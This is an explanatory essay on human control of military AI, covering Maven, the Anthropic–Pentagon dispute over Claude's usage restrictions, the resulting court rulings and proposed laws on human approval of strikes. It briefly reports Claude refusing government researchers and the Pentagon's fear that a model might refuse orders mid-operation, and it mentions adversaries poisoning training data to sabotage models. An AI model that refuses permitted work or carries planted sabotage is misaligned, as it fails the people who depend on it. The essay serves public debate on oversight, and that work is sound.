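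Missile defence leaves too little time for a real human check, but going without one is also dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that proposes AI legislation, notes that the crew who shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003 had less than ten seconds between detecting it and hitting it. Nobody can investigate an aircraft in that time, so people have to exercise control beforehand by deciding where, when and at what the system may fire.

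### Why separation is difficult

An army can keep a benefit that passes the test and still lose control later, because the same software often serves both analysis and attack. According to CSIS, Palantir described in March 2026 feeding detections from another developer's AI into Maven, where AI agents could search and analyse them. An army could buy software to count trucks near a ceasefire line and later send its detections to a targeting team without changing the model. To prevent this, the army would need to limit where the results can go, because limits on the model would not be enough.

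*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that the debate about dangerous uses of commercial AI models had concentrated on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, for which armies were already using AI. Developers train the models on vast amounts of data, including personal information, and cannot reliably stop that information from helping someone find targets. An enemy might also sabotage a model by planting misleading material where developers collect their training data. The paper concluded that it may be necessary to keep commercial models and personal data separate from military systems.

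That would protect privacy and make sabotage harder, but armies would lose many of the recent advances in language models. It also wouldn't guarantee human control, because an army could train its own model and connect it to the same weapons.

Another obstacle is that Maven lets a user go from detection to strike in one interface. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said people had previously been "literally moving detections left and right" between systems. This was slow, but each transfer gave another person a chance to question the target. Staff could also lose information in a transfer, as they did with the analyst's remark about the Minab school. An army that separates these steps again would have to make sure doubts about a target still reach the person who approves the strike.

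The approval step may be only a software setting. If a drone can already recognise a truck and steer into it, a developer could remove the need for a pilot's approval across the whole fleet with an update. Operators can also remove the step by accident. After the Tornado shootdown, the US Army kept Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Then a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, and according to ARI, that order automatically triggered the second friendly-fire shootdown.

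Faster intelligence also gives commanders a much stronger reason to cut human review, because the review takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose finding a target takes 60 minutes and reviewing it takes ten. Dropping the review would shorten the process by only 14%. If AI cuts the search to five minutes, the same ten-minute review takes up two-thirds of the total, and dropping it would make the process three times as fast.

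### Anthropic's two restrictions

The most prominent attempt to separate the uses of military AI was Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million. American intelligence and defence agencies have used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened after the contract was signed.

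Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), they also allowed weapons development. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

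Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too risky to use and the second that it is essential.

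Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The United States attacked Iran the next day and used Claude in the campaign. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, but the next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official leading the negotiations, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

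### Both sides' reasons

Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for autonomous warfare mainly because the model was not reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said these limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

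Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, made the same point, saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argued in a statement from the institute that a company may decline the government's business but shouldn't embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

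This argument has some force even for people who share Anthropic's concerns, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Michael also said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. That would not work in an emergency, although a contract could list the exceptions in advance. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

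According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, Anthropic's restrictions would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time. The disagreement was about who would decide whether to allow these uses later. No American law described here bans autonomous weapons, so "any lawful use" leaves that decision largely to the Pentagon. By June the United States was reportedly pushing to use such weapons.

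Both sides also worried that Claude might behave unpredictably. Anthropic feared that Claude might kill the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse an order during an operation. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during combat. The California court found that Anthropic had no means of doing so. After delivering a model, the company cannot change it, shut it down or see what the military asks it.

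For the same reason, Anthropic couldn't enforce its restrictions, which the court called a "purely contractual limit". If an officer had used Claude to help run an autonomous weapon, the company would probably have learned about it from a journalist or a contractor.

The restrictions also did not cover most targeting. Claude could help staff list and rank targets in Iran without breaching either restriction, because people still approved the strikes. The contract might have kept Claude out of a drone that chose its own targets, but it could not have given the people who reviewed the Minab school as a target more time or better information.

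### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August the California court struck down the designation based on a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage Claude.

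The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court was unwilling to spare one company financial harm by managing how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the designation and did not doubt the company's "noble intentions".

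The wording of the laws partly explains the difference. The second law, from 2018, covers manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever the motive. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the model after delivery, but the judges thought it was enough that the company trains the model and could supply updates.

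The evidence that Claude might fail the military was thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the majority relied on two incidents: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. But according to the California record, the researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The same record says that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about an operation, and that Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

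The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

The California injunction still blocks the wider ban, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its own systems and tell contractors not to use it in military work, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court does not appear to have decided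 yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, any other supplier that builds limits into its product risks the same label as Anthropic. The ruling therefore threatens limits set by a product's design as well as those set by contract.

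Michael was still defending the designation on 20 November. He told CNBC that Anthropic's terms prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description goes beyond the two restrictions in the court record and contradicts RedState's account that Anthropic permitted weapons development.

### What the other companies accepted

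OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to CSIS. Under Hegseth's January order, their contracts should contain the "any lawful use" clause. He told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had. But a company could accept the clause and still negotiate safeguards elsewhere in its contract, so we can't infer the full terms from the order alone.

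OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". Dario Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He runs a rival company, Anthropic, and wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, so his view is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. If the layer is software that blocks certain requests, it could prevent uses that Anthropic's contract could only prohibit, provided the Pentagon can't switch it off.

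A restriction in one company's contract does little if the customer can buy a similar product elsewhere. Anthropic had some bargaining power because the Pentagon depended on it. Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and said it would not let that happen again. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can replace any company that objects, so restrictions would work only if all the main suppliers insisted on them. Even so, the public learned from the dispute about terms that the Pentagon and its suppliers might otherwise have settled privately.

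### Design, procedure and law

A designer can build the limit into the weapon. For example, the warhead might arm only after a separate device sends it a coded approval for a particular target. If this lock is a physical part, an army would have to modify every weapon to remove it, which is slower and more conspicuous than a software update. The drawback, as listed in the table, is that a drone that loses its link before anyone approves a target cannot attack. An army that expects heavy jamming may refuse to buy such a weapon.

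Military procedure is more flexible. A commander can require a 30-minute review for buildings and a one-minute review for launchers, then change the rule as the army learns. But commanders can also drop a procedure when they are in a hurry. Vetting the intelligence behind a planned target was optional before the Minab strike, and Central Command left its civilian-harm team out of the planning. The Patriot standby order, also a procedure, failed because the director didn't know or didn't remember what "ready" would do.

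Only a law would bind every supplier and every defence secretary until Congress changed it. ARI proposes a law requiring that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defences that cannot wait five seconds would be exempt.

ARI bases the five-second figure on research suggesting that people can barely begin to understand a situation in under three seconds and gain little from extra time after about seven. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars, who have an easier task than an officer trying to work out whether a truck is carrying ammunition or food. ARI itself writes that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which makes five seconds look too short.

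An officer could also easily meet ARI's five-second minimum without exercising any judgement. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes. The Israeli officer who described spending 20 seconds on each name took four times as long as ARI would require. ARI acknowledges that five seconds does not guarantee meaningful oversight. Its better argument is that the rule would make human approval the default, so an army would have to justify removing it.

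ARI's other proposal could do more for decision-support systems. Before the Pentagon buys an AI system, the developer would have to document its training data, its known failures and the uses it is unsuitable for. ARI gives the example of Maven's early image recognition, which developers had trained mainly on pictures from Afghanistan. When staff tried using it to monitor refugees in Ukraine in 2022, it was of little help until they added Ukrainian images.

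Central Command's staff might also have learned from such a document that Maven did not check for outdated intelligence. Some of them reportedly assumed it did. The document would help only if staff read it and developers updated it along with the software. A law could require the developer to repeat the warning about outdated intelligence on the screen where people approve targets.

Congress would be poorly placed to set the length of every review, because a review time that suits a missile target would be useless for a school. It could instead require approval by default, a record of each decision and notice of every exception, and let the military set longer review times for particular targets. Contracts could then require suppliers to build in the necessary record-keeping and locks, and each company would have less need to negotiate its own rules of war.

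### Will rivals keep a human in the loop?

The strongest practical objection to requiring human approval is that a country that does so may lose to one that doesn't. Hegseth has demanded that the military adopt AI at "wartime speed", and a British official has warned that adversaries "won't care" about keeping a human in the loop. Whether they are right depends on what limits an army in a particular battle.

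Requiring human approval for each strike does a military the most harm when a target appears briefly, weapons are plentiful and there won't be another chance to strike. A ship that waits for permission to fire at each of 20 incoming missiles may sink. The requirement can do just as much harm when communications are jammed. If both sides lose contact with their drones before the drones find any enemy trucks, only the side whose drones can choose targets themselves will destroy any.

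When weapons are scarcer than targets, human review can help an army win. Suppose software flags 100 objects, of which 70 are real targets and 30 are decoys, and every missile hits. An army that fires at everything uses 100 missiles to destroy 70 targets. If reviewers reject 20 decoys but the delay lets 10 real targets escape, the army destroys 60 targets with 70 missiles. If it finds and reviews more objects like these, its remaining 30 missiles will destroy about 26 more targets, for a total of 86.

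This calculation assumes that people can recognise decoys that fool the software. If the software is better than people at spotting decoys, the review wastes time without saving missiles. But an enemy who learns how a program responds can design decoys for it or, as ARI warns, corrupt the data that developers use to train it. The army might not discover the problem until its drones had attacked decoys, or its own vehicles, for days.

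The Patriot shootdowns show that poor control can destroy friendly aircraft and kill their crews as well as civilians. The Army responded by restricting how its launchers could fire, which made the system less available. Removing human approval may therefore make an army faster only until its first serious mistake leads to similar restrictions.

Ukraine is the closest test of restraint under pressure, because its defence ministry still forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Its experience shows that an army can fight a stronger rival under such a rule, but nobody has published an estimate of how many more attacks would have succeeded without it.

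A rival's misconduct also doesn't cancel an army's legal duty to spare civilians. A rival's speed can create a military need for faster decisions, as with fast missiles, but that need is often narrow. It doesn't justify rushing the review of a target such as a building that has stood in the same place for ten years.
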